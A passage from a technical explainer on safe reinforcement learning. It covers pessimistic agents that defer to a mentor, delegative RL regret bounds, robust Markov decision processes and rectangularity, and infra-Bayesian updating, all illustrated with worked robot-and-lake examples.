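Choosing heads half the time isn't enough for this. After any choice of tails, an agent that never let heads outnumber tails would do best to alternate, tails then heads. With a discount factor of 0.9, that has a value of only about 0.737, because each reward of 1 arrives one step late. So after every tails, the agent must choose enough heads within a bounded number of steps that heads make up more than half of that stretch. Its long-run share of heads is therefore strictly above one half.

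Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1. The example shows that it doesn't, because a long enough record of choices distinguishes the two at any β. This difference makes the agent more useful, since the mentor's choices of tails are wasted. But the mentor already chooses heads half the time, so the agent improves on it by picking the better of two familiar actions. The theorem doesn't cover improvements that the mentor has never demonstrated.

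A program that imitated the mentor would presumably also match the mentor's performance and ask for help less and less. Cohen and Hutter therefore accept that the case for their agent over an imitator rests on its outperforming some mentors, and that they have only informal arguments for this in complex environments. One is that when β is near 0, the agent plans with only its most probable model, which should make its performance close to optimal and better than most people's. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, more pessimistic agents should still do modestly better than a human.

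The robot at the lake shows such a sudden drop. If the ice is smooth, its value falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when it switches from the ice to the road at β = 0.9. An agent that makes thousands of different decisions might lose its advantage more gradually, but nobody has shown that it would keep any advantage at the levels of β that the safety theorem seems to need.

### Why there is no deadline

None of these results quantifies how long the agent takes. Researchers usually do this by bounding regret. A learner does well by this standard if its average loss per step tends to 0 as its horizon grows.

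*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show that traps make such a bound impossible without further help. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that starts with a with probability p falls into the trap on its first step with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. In at least one of them, it therefore loses on average about half or more of the reward it could have had, however long it runs.

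Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps or by returning the agent to the start after every episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A mentor can break the tie. With both environments in its model set, the pessimistic agent finds that either action might yield no reward forever, so Y is 0 and it asks the mentor. The mentor chooses an action, and the resulting reward of 1 rules out the wrong model. This works so well because there are only two models, both very simple. For general environments, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite bounds on performance, only on errors in predicting the results of the agent's current policy. Everyone who has proved a finite performance bound with a mentor has assumed more about the environment.

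### A short list of worlds and a sane advisor

Kosoy assumes a finite number N of hypotheses. Each consists of a Markov decision process with finitely many states and a policy for the mentor, here called the advisor. The rewards of the states are known. In every hypothesis the advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

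At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and begins to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still holds implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If so, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor.

Kosoy's agent also considers the worst case over models, but in a different way from Cohen and Hutter's. It pursues reward under one randomly drawn hypothesis, but rules out any action that is unsafe under even one surviving hypothesis, however good the action looks under the others. Like the pessimistic agent, it needs a way to keep far-fetched hypotheses from ruling out every action, so it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. With N hypotheses, the probability that it discards the true one is at most η(N − 1), which is 1.9% for 20 hypotheses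 and a threshold of 0.001.

Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor, so the agent also learns from the advisor's choices. If the advisor drives onto the lake, that choice alone rules out every hypothesis in which the lake is a trap, since a sane advisor wouldn't have done it. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't use this evidence.

It also explains why the agent eventually stops delegating. When the agent delegates because of a veto, hypotheses with a share of at least η imply that the advisor takes the vetoed action with a probability above ε, while others with a share of at least η imply that the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore gives the agent at least about η × ε of information in expectation. The agent began with only ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N / (η × ε).

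With suitable settings, and with γ close enough to 1, the regret (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) sixteen times as long halves the bound on regret and doubles the number of delegations. For example, when the horizon goes from 10,000 to 160,000 steps, the first factor falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the second rises from 10 to 20. The constant in the regret bound grows a little faster than N^1.5, so the bound is useful only for a short list of hypotheses. The designer must also fix the settings for the horizon in advance.

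The regret here is measured against the *optimal* policy, which is a stronger guarantee than Cohen and Hutter could give. For example, a random advisor is sane at a slot machine with several levers, because no lever is a trap, and the agent still learns to pull the best one. But the guarantee depends on the advisor being ε-sane, and a human who would make a fatal mistake once in a million steps isn't ε-sane for any ε.

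### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped world-models in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, because computing a posterior over them is intractable in complex environments. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent never sees the probabilities, only the mentor's action when it asks. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step minus the agent's.

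Plaut and colleagues use the distance between inputs instead of world-models. They assume that an agent that copies what the mentor would do at a nearby input loses at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. They call this assumption local generalisation.

That isn't enough by itself. They proved that if the number of requests grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret tends to 1, so an agent may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when its mentor is perfectly safe. For example, if the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into many small sections and a coin toss determines the right action in each, a request in one section gives the agent no information about the others, and it can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

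Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 requests and 30,000 sections, with L = 1. The agent has never asked in at least 96.7% of the sections, so it guesses wrong at about 483,000 steps. Because the sections are narrow, each wrong guess adds on average about 1 in 120,000 to the danger, but together they cut the agent's chance of getting through to about 2%.

A mentor's policy is unlikely to switch at random 30,000 times, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is simple by one of two measures. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", it is 1, because no such rule brakes at 50 metres but not at 10. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes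 that an adversary who picks the inputs one by one can force on the best possible learner. For the same braking rules it is infinite, since the adversary can always pick a distance between the last "brake" and the last "don't brake". The paper's guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs if the Littlestone dimension is finite. They also hold if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are spread out, so that no small region is too likely.

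The algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and shifts weight towards the policies that agreed with the mentor. It also asks if the mentor never took the action it is about to take at a stored input close enough to the current one. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Over a horizon of T steps, expected regret is then at most of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. The *total* extra risk of catastrophe therefore tends to 0 as the horizon grows, whereas ordinary regret bounds limit only the average loss per step.

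The three researchers left open whether an agent that avoids catastrophe could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, answered yes for Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, under similar assumptions. They compare the agent's reward with that of a mentor that starts in the same state but follows its own trajectory, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to a mentor that didn't.

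This loss has two parts. One comes from the agent reaching worse states than the mentor, and the other from it taking worse actions in the states it reaches. Both are small if the agent rarely departs from the mentor in a way that matters. The total loss is at most T + 1 times the regret of the catastrophe problem, so if that regret tends to 0, so does the average loss per step.

The bounds on lost reward and on requests both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), leaving aside constants and logarithms. As a share of all steps, this comes to:

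| Dimensions of the state space (n) | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With a hundred dimensions, which is few for a camera image, the guarantee allows the agent to ask the mentor at nearly every step for longer than anyone would run it. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They add that it needs a perfect measure of how far a state is from familiar ones, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem.

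Both of these algorithms check only whether the agent's current state is familiar, and neither takes a worst case over world-models. The phrase "worst-case regret" in their theorems refers to the worst case over the environments that the proof covers. In one respect, asking in every unfamiliar state is safer than Cohen and Hutter's rule. When a landslide starts above the road, their pessimistic robot may not ask its mentor for help, because it expects the mentor to stay on the road too. An agent that asks in every unfamiliar state would ask at once. But this agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never from rewards, so if the mentor chooses between heads and tails at random, the agent cannot discover that heads gives more reward.

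## Planning over many steps and the cost of computing it

So far the robot has compared two or three plans, with each plan's value under each model given in advance. A real policy has to specify an action for every possible history. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm enumerates every history up to the point where discounting makes the remaining rewards too small to matter. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated error of 0.01, that point is 44 steps ahead. If the agent has two actions and there are ten possible combinations of observation and reward at each step, there are about 10⁵⁷ histories of that length. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only when its class of world-models is very simple.

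To run the worst-case rule on a computer, researchers usually bring back the Markov assumption. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the agent needs one value per state instead of one per history, and a computer can easily handle a table of a few thousand states.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process applies the pessimistic agent's objective in a simpler setting. The agent knows the states, the actions and usually the rewards, and takes the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. The idea dates from 1973, but two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, made it practical. According to Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), these two papers were the first to propose efficient ways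 of doing the central calculation, for sets of a special shape.

That shape is called rectangular. A set of world-models is (s, a)-rectangular if an imaginary adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for each state but must choose jointly for all the actions available there.

Suppose the robot can cross the lake on its east or west side, and a current has thinned the ice on one of them. An s-rectangular set can contain just two possibilities, "east is thin" and "west is thin". An (s, a)-rectangular set with these two must also contain "both are thin". Now add a second lake further along the same river, where the current thins the same side. If the set contains only models in which the thin side is the same at both lakes, it isn't rectangular in either sense, because the adversary's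 choice at the first lake determines which side is thin at the second.

With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the best worst-case value v(s) of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a): (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward, U(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over the next state s′, and 1 − γ is the same scaling factor as before. The equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the minimum. With an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a probability π(a) for each action, and the adversary answers with one joint choice P for the whole state:

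v(s) = max over π, min over P in U(s): Σ π(a) [ (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | a) v(s′) ]

Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for v, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess and repeating. Suppose that each day the robot earns 0.6 by the road or 0.9 by the ice. The chance of breaking through the ice, which ends all later reward, is somewhere between 0 and 10%. The adversary always picks 10%. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0, the calculation goes like this:

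| Round | Road | Ice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.090 | Ice |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.163 | Ice |
| 6 | 0.338 | 0.340 | Ice |
| 7 | 0.366 | 0.365 | Road |
| In the limit | 0.600 | 0.576 | Road |

After t rounds the robot has in effect planned t steps ahead. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so 39 rounds bring the estimated value within 0.01 of the true value, 0.6. If the robot plans no more than six days ahead, it crosses the ice even if it is pessimistic, because it has too little future reward to lose. Planning further ahead, it would still cross if its data showed that the chance of breaking through was at most 5%, because it avoids the ice only when that chance could be above about 5.6%.

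### Which sets a computer can handle

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems.

Grand-Clément proves this with the old puzzle of whether a map of n towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The robot starts in its home town, has no choices and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at home. The model set contains every way of assigning probabilities to the roads so that those on the roads out of each town add up to 1, as do those on the roads into it. An adversary trying to keep the robot away from home can't make the average gap between visits longer than n steps, and can make every gap exactly n steps only if the round trip exists. Computing the worst-case value therefore solves the puzzle. The set isn't rectangular,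 because the rule about roads into a town ties each town's probabilities to those of the others.

Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy can be NP-hard with only two models in the set. The pessimistic agent's objective can therefore be hard to compute even for a short list of simple world-models, let alone for every program within some limit of time and memory.

The problem is much easier when only the rewards are uncertain. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of possible reward functions, a linear programme finds the best policy, and the set of models needn't be rectangular. This assumes that the policy can't react to rewards as they arrive. This is roughly the situation of a robot that has a reliable map but doesn't know whether lava is good or bad.

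Linear programming has long solved ordinary Markov decision processes, but the minimum over world-models makes it hard to extend to robust ones. Grand-Clément describes a linear programme for the (s, a)-rectangular case that needs a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy. With 30 states and two actions, that is more than a billion blocks, and he calls such programmes "most likely impractical". Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, construct a programme for the same case whose size grows only polynomially when the discount factor is fixed. It encodes a finite number of rounds of robust policy iteration, which alternates between finding a policy's worst case and improving the policy. They also prove bounds on the number of arithmetic operations that don't depend on how many digits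 the probabilities have.

The fixed discount factor is an important condition because the computation that most of these algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ). This quantity is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999, so planning for a farsighted agent takes far more computation.

The s-rectangular case is harder because every update is a small game between the agent's mixture of actions and the adversary's joint choice. Ho and colleagues study sets that limit, for each state, how far the transition probabilities of all its actions together may stray from the best estimates. Their method reduces each update to a few simpler problems and solves the whole process several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, often taking only a logarithmic factor longer than the non-robust problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* gives a method for continuous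 states, such as a drone's position and speed, that needs about a hundred times as many simulated transitions for a tenfold gain in accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do better than that rate.

Pessimism itself therefore adds little computation, as long as the designer can list or simulate the states and accepts a rectangular set. However, using a rectangular set can change what the agent does.

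### What rectangularity costs

Suppose the robot has two models of the next two days, and nothing it does affects its reward. Under the first model it earns 0 today and 1 tomorrow. Under the second it earns 1 today and 0 tomorrow. Ignoring discounting, the total is 1 under either model, so it is also 1 when an adversary must choose one model for the whole future. An adversary who can choose again each day uses the first model today and the second tomorrow, which makes the total 0. With ten models of ten days, each predicting a reward of 0 on a different day and 1 on the other nine, the total is 9 if the adversary chooses once and 0 if it chooses daily.

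An agent with a rectangular set thus can't represent the belief that something will go wrong once, at an unknown time. If the set allows any one day to be bad, it also allows every day to be bad. Grand-Clément shows that letting the adversary choose again after seeing each state and action has the same effect as enlarging a set of models to the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set that contains it.

A different step-by-step equation wouldn't avoid this in general. Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, discount factor and starting point only if the set is s-rectangular after adding all averages of its members. There are exceptions for some special problems. Ho and colleagues mention sets that link the probabilities of different states, and sets in which a few hidden factors determine all the probabilities, but methods for these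 sets need further restrictions.

How much this extra pessimism matters depends on where the uncertainty comes from. The weather can turn bad every day, so assuming the worst case anew each day is reasonable. But whether an agent's reward depends on the number typed at a keyboard or on the operators' satisfaction is fixed by how people built the system. The agent has no reason to plan as if the answer could change from step to step in whatever way hurts it most.

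### Cohen and Hutter's two versions of the agent

Cohen and Hutter define the pessimistic agent by giving each policy its lowest value over the whole future under any single model in the set. The algorithm in their appendix instead works backwards from the last step it considers, taking a separate minimum over the model set at every step and choosing the action with the highest resulting value. They present this as a close approximation of the policy in the definition, but the two methods can give very different values. In the two-day example, the definition gives a worst case of 1 and the algorithm gives 0. If the robot were offered a certain 0.3 on each day instead, it would decline under the definition and accept under the algorithm.

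The algorithm also considers futures that no model in the set predicts. If the robot earns 0 today, the second model is false, yet the algorithm still uses it for tomorrow because it keeps the same set throughout its calculation. Dropping models once they are ruled out would fix this example, but not a noisy version in which each 1 becomes a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and each 0 becomes a 10% chance. The expected total is still 1 under either model, while the day-by-day worst case is 0.2. If the models started with equal weights, a first day without reward reduces the second model's weight to 10%, so at β = 0.95 that model stays in the set.

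The safety theorem still holds when the adversary can switch models at each step. The adversary can also keep the same model throughout, so the step-by-step worst-case value is never higher than that under a single model. An action that is worth 0 because of a disaster variant is therefore still worth 0, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The performance theorems would need new proofs for the algorithm, because the existing proofs concern the single minimum. The likely harm is that the agent undervalues its own plans and relies on its mentor for longer.

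The lava experiments give a little evidence for the step-by-step version, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot did much better when its adversary chose at every step. A designer who worries mainly about disaster may do better to define the agent by the algorithm, but that agent would differ from the one in the theorems.

### When tossing a coin helps

In the earlier example of the lake with thin ice on one side, crossing on the solid side is worth 1 and crossing on the thin side is worth 0. The robot has two models, one with the thin ice on the east side and one with it on the west. Always choosing east has a worst-case expected reward of 0, and so does always choosing west, but tossing a fair coin to choose has an expected reward of 0.5 under both models.

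Choosing an action at random helps only if the adversary can't see which action is drawn. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, state the usual convention that the environment knows the agent's probabilities but not the action it draws. If the thin ice could move after the robot had picked a side, randomising would be useless. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary respond to the chosen action in this way, so an agent with such a set never needs to randomise. Conversely, Grand-Clément shows that if deterministic policies are enough for every reward function, discount factor and starting point, then the set must be (s, a)-rectangular once all averages of its members are added.

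Cohen and Hutter restrict their agent to deterministic policies and say that one of these is always optimal. This is true of their algorithm, in which the adversary responds to each action after seeing it, but not of their definition, as the bridge and tunnel example showed. At this lake, a deterministic robot finds that every option has a worst-case value of 0, so it asks its mentor, although choosing by coin flip would have guaranteed it an expected value of 0.5.

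The restriction matters less when the robot can learn from its mistakes. Suppose it crosses every day, the thin side never changes, and choosing it costs only that day's reward. With a discount factor of 0.9:

| Plan | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Use the same side every day | 0 |
| Toss a coin every day | 0.5 |
| Try one side, and switch for good if it pays nothing | 0.9 |
| Toss a coin on the first day, and switch for good if that side pays nothing | 0.95 |

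Grand-Clément uses the same two models to show that a policy which reacts to its rewards beats the best policy that doesn't. Most of the gain comes from learning, and banning the coin lowers the worst-case expected reward by only 0.05.

The step-by-step algorithm gives all four plans a value of 0, because its adversary can move the thin ice every day to whichever side the robot picks. This is a general feature of rectangular planning. Grand-Clément proves that when the set is rectangular and convex, some policy that looks only at the present state does as well in the worst case as any policy that learns, so the agent's calculations give experiments no value. Cohen and Hutter's agent would still learn if it used the algorithm, because it updates its weights after every real observation, but its plans wouldn't account for that learning.

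### Abandoning the plan

A pessimistic agent that replans after each observation may drop a plan for no good reason. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a fair coin to choose a robot's job for the day. On heads, the robot runs a boat, which earns 1 if the lake is open and 0 if it is frozen. On tails, it makes a delivery, either over the ice, which earns 1 if the lake is frozen and 0 if it is open, or by a slow road, which earns 0.4. The robot has one model in which the lake is frozen and one in which it is open, and the coin gives no information about the lake.

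| Plan made before the toss | Lake frozen | Lake open | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| If tails, take the ice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If tails, take the road | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before the toss, the robot plans to take the ice, because the boat and the ice hedge each other. The coin then lands tails, which rules out the boat. The ice now has a worst case of 0 and the road a worst case of 0.4, so the robot takes the road. It changes its plan even though it has learned nothing about the lake. Evaluated before the toss, the policy it actually follows guarantees only 0.2.

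A robot that foresaw this would prefer to commit itself before seeing the coin, and would give up as much as 0.3 of value to avoid seeing it. A Bayesian agent never has a reason to give up value to avoid information, because it can always act as though it hadn't received it, and won't later regret doing so.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best plan an agent can make before learning its starting state guarantees an expected reward of 1/4. If the agent makes a new plan once it knows the state, the guarantee drops to 0.

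Cohen and Hutter's agent has this flaw by definition, because at every step it makes a new plan for the whole future and carries out only the first action. The flaw also affects when the agent asks for help. Before the toss, the agent calculates its own worst-case value as 0.5. If its mentor would earn 0.4 under both models, the agent calculates no gain from asking and never asks, even though following the mentor would guarantee twice as much as the policy the agent will actually follow.

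The standard remedy in economics, proposed by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider in 2003, is to require the set of distributions to be rectangular. Here that means adding the missing combinations, including a model in which the lake is frozen if the coin lands heads and open if it lands tails. Under this model the boat earns nothing on heads and the ice earns nothing on tails, so the worst case for the plan to take the ice is now 0. The robot therefore plans from the start to take the road, and it does so when the coin lands tails. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* also lists consistency over time among the benefits of rectangularity.

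This fix stops the robot from changing its plan, but the guarantee is still 0.2, and the robot has to consider the odd possibility that a coin toss decides whether a lake freezes. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm amounts to the same fix, which works only while the set of models doesn't change. Their agent's set changes with the evidence, so an observation that removes a model from the set or restores one can still overturn a plan.

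A designer could make the robot keep to the plan it made before the toss. This preserves the guarantee of 0.5, but an agent that always did this would have to plan for every possible history at the start. The infra-Bayesian update, which the next section describes, instead keeps track of what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed the other way.

### Breaking ties

The worst-case rule ranks policies only by their lowest value, so it often leaves several tied. Abate and colleagues give an example with two states. The first gives no reward and the second gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent can try to reach the second state in two ways, which succeed with probability ξ and 2ξ per attempt, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. Once there, it has an even chance of falling back at each step. If ξ is 0, neither way works, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 from the first state. The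 rule therefore doesn't distinguish between them, although the second way is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, always using the first way has a value of 0.29 and always using the second has a value of 0.45.

They call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. They propose choosing, among the policies with the highest worst-case value, one that is also best-effort. They prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and their algorithm adds only a small overhead to robust value iteration.

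For a finite list of models, a simple way to choose among the tied policies is to take one with the highest total over all the models, as Grand-Clément does in a proof. In his example, one policy earns 1 under both models and another earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Their worst cases are equal, so the second policy is chosen for its higher total. A third policy earns 1/2 under the first model and 4 under the second. It is also best-effort, but it isn't among the tied policies because its worst case is lower.

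Cohen and Hutter break ties arbitrarily. In the two-state example their agent would ask its mentor, because every policy is worth 0, but this doesn't help with ties at higher values. Suppose the robot's three models of the lake gave the ice values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and all three gave the road 0.6. Both routes then have a worst case of 0.6, so an arbitrary tie-break could pick either. A best-effort robot crosses the ice, because the ice is at least as good as the road under every model in the set.

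A designer who distrusts the set of world-models might want to break ties the opposite way, in favour of the familiar option. The models excluded from the set may include one in which the ice breaks, whereas a winter of driving has tested the road. The safety theorem permits either choice, since its proof requires only that the chosen plan has a positive worst-case value. Preferring the familiar option seems more natural for a machine meant to be wary of the new, even though it gives up the extra reward that best-effort policies are designed to collect.

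## When the true world is not in the set

However close β is to 1, the model set can't include a model that isn't on the agent's list. Learning theorists call the assumption that the true environment is on the list "realisability". Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the list contains every world-model whose probabilities some program can approximate, but no computer could run an agent with that list. Their safety theorem still assumes that the true environment is on the list when limits on time and memory make the list smaller.

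### An agent smaller than its world

Suppose two delivery robots of the same design share a road, and each must predict whether the other will give way. To choose an action, each robot compares policies across all the models in its set, which takes more computation than running any one of those models. A model that predicted the other robot exactly would have to repeat that whole comparison, which would exceed the time and memory limits for models in the set. Neither robot's set therefore contains the true world-model.

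A robot on its own can have the same problem. A world-model receives the robot's actions as input, so it has to model how the robot chose them only if something nearby depends on the workings of the robot's computer, such as a person who reads its code and plans around it. This is because, in general, an agent can't specify a hypothesis that is computationally more complex than itself, and a world containing the agent is more complex than the agent (Brittany Gelb, 2025, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*).

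*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version of this problem from game theory that doesn't depend on computing power. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. But a strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if Alice plays one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false. Nobody has yet found a general and natural class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members.

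A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of n points and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But a learner that can choose the network can identify the function by choosing one in which every point is connected to every other, because the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. Vanessa Kosoy, who devised the delegative agent described earlier, replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. The trick wouldn't help Cohen and Hutter's agent anyway, because the agent has to compute each model's predictions to weigh the model.

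### Confident and wrong

Leaving the true world-model out of the set does little harm if some model in the set comes close to it. Gelb gives the example of an agent that watches a coin and assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads, with all chances equally likely at first. After seeing k heads in n flips, the agent assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the flips strictly alternate, this probability approaches one half, which is the best that any model in the set can do.

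Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After 1,023 flips the agent has seen 341 heads, so it estimates the chance of heads at 0.33 and is 95% sure that the true figure lies between about 0.30 and 0.36. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. After those flips the agent is just as sure that the chance is about 0.67, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails. The agent grows more confident as it sees more data, but its predictions don't become more accurate.

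Taking the worst case doesn't fix this. Suppose heads means that a ferry runs that day, and a pessimistic robot has two models, one in which the ferry runs on two thirds of days and one in which it runs on one third. Each day with a ferry doubles the odds in favour of the first model, and each day without one halves them. After 2,047 days the odds are 2⁶⁸³ to 1, so the robot has dropped the second model from its set at any β a designer would plausibly choose. Its worst case is then a two-thirds chance of a ferry each day, but no ferry runs for the next 2,048 days.

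### Which proofs need the truth

All of Cohen and Hutter's performance results assume realisability for both the environment and the mentor's policy. They depend on the merging lemma, by which every model in the set comes to agree with the truth about what the agent and mentor actually do. The ferry example shows how this agreement fails. Without the lemma, nothing guarantees that the agent will catch up with its mentor or stop asking for help.

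The safety proof also assumes that the true environment is on the list. It tracks the disaster variant of the true environment, which is on the list only because the true environment is, and its bound includes the true environment's prior weight. The proof limits how far that weight can fall by averaging over the true probabilities, so the limit holds only for the true environment.

The agent may still avoid causing an event E when the true world is not on the list of models, even though the proof assumes it is. False models also have disaster variants for E, and Ebtekar and Cohen's method of counting all the variants together applies to them too. Suppose the prior gives every program's variant at least a thousandth of that program's own weight. Until E happens, each variant predicts exactly as well as its original, so the variants together hold at least a thousandth of the posterior. A set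 that covers more than 99.9% of the posterior must then include at least one variant. The agent therefore won't cause E, whatever the true environment is, as long as some model on the list still allows what has happened so far. Cohen and Hutter don't make this argument, which covers only events that a program can recognise when the agent acts and guarantees nothing about reward.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

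Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and a hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set. A Bayesian hypothesis about a string of bits gives a probability for every bit, but an infra-Bayesian one can be as loose as "every other bit is a 0", which is the set of all distributions with that property. The agent can learn and use this pattern even if no program could predict the remaining bits.

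The sets are closed and convex, like the one in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, and are known as credal sets. A hypothesis Ψ assigns to any reward function f a lower expectation:

lower expectation of f = the minimum, over μ in Ψ, of E_μ[f]

An agent can still have a prior over several hypotheses. It then averages their lower expectations by weight, so it takes the worst case within each hypothesis but not across them. Suppose the robot at the lake gives weight 0.8 to "the ice holds with probability at least 0.7" and 0.2 to "the ice holds with probability at most 0.5". If crossing is worth 0.9 when the ice holds and 0 when it breaks, the two lower expectations are 0.63 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.504. The road is worth 0.6, so the robot takes it. It would cross if the first hypothesis had a weight above about 0.95.

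Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A player may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Bob is a Bayesian whose models treat Omega's choice as unrelated to the answers, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one he will get wrong. He wins only when he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid's single hypothesis includes every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. In the worst case she would lose money by betting, so she declines.

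A Bayesian with a correct model of Omega would decline too, so Bob's trouble comes from not having that model on his list. Tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict would also work, since random answers gain 5 cents on average whichever question Omega asks. Appel and Kosoy don't let their agent count on such a coin, because they treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or other agents may be able to read it.

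### Keeping account of the branch that didn't happen

In the last section, a robot planned to take the ice if a dispatcher's coin landed tails, then abandoned that plan when it did, even though the toss revealed nothing about the lake. Heads would have given the robot a boat, worth 1 if the lake was open and 0 if it was frozen. Tails left it a choice between the ice, worth 1 if the lake was frozen and 0 if it was open, and a road worth 0.4 either way.

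An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping two numbers with each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Together they form an affine measure, which values a reward function f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b

At the start λ is 1 and b is 0. After each observation, the agent does three things:

1. It multiplies λ by the probability that μ gave to the observation, and conditions μ on it.
2. It adds to b the reward it would have expected on the branches that the observation ruled out, multiplied by their probability and by the old λ.
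3. It shifts and rescales all the measures in the same way, so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

When the dispatcher's coin lands tails, the first two steps give:

| | Lake frozen | Lake open | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Offset, from the boat | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | |
| Take the ice | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
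| Take the road | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.2 |

These are the values the two plans had before the toss, so the robot still chooses the ice. The third step doubles every value, which doesn't change the choice. If the agent has only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

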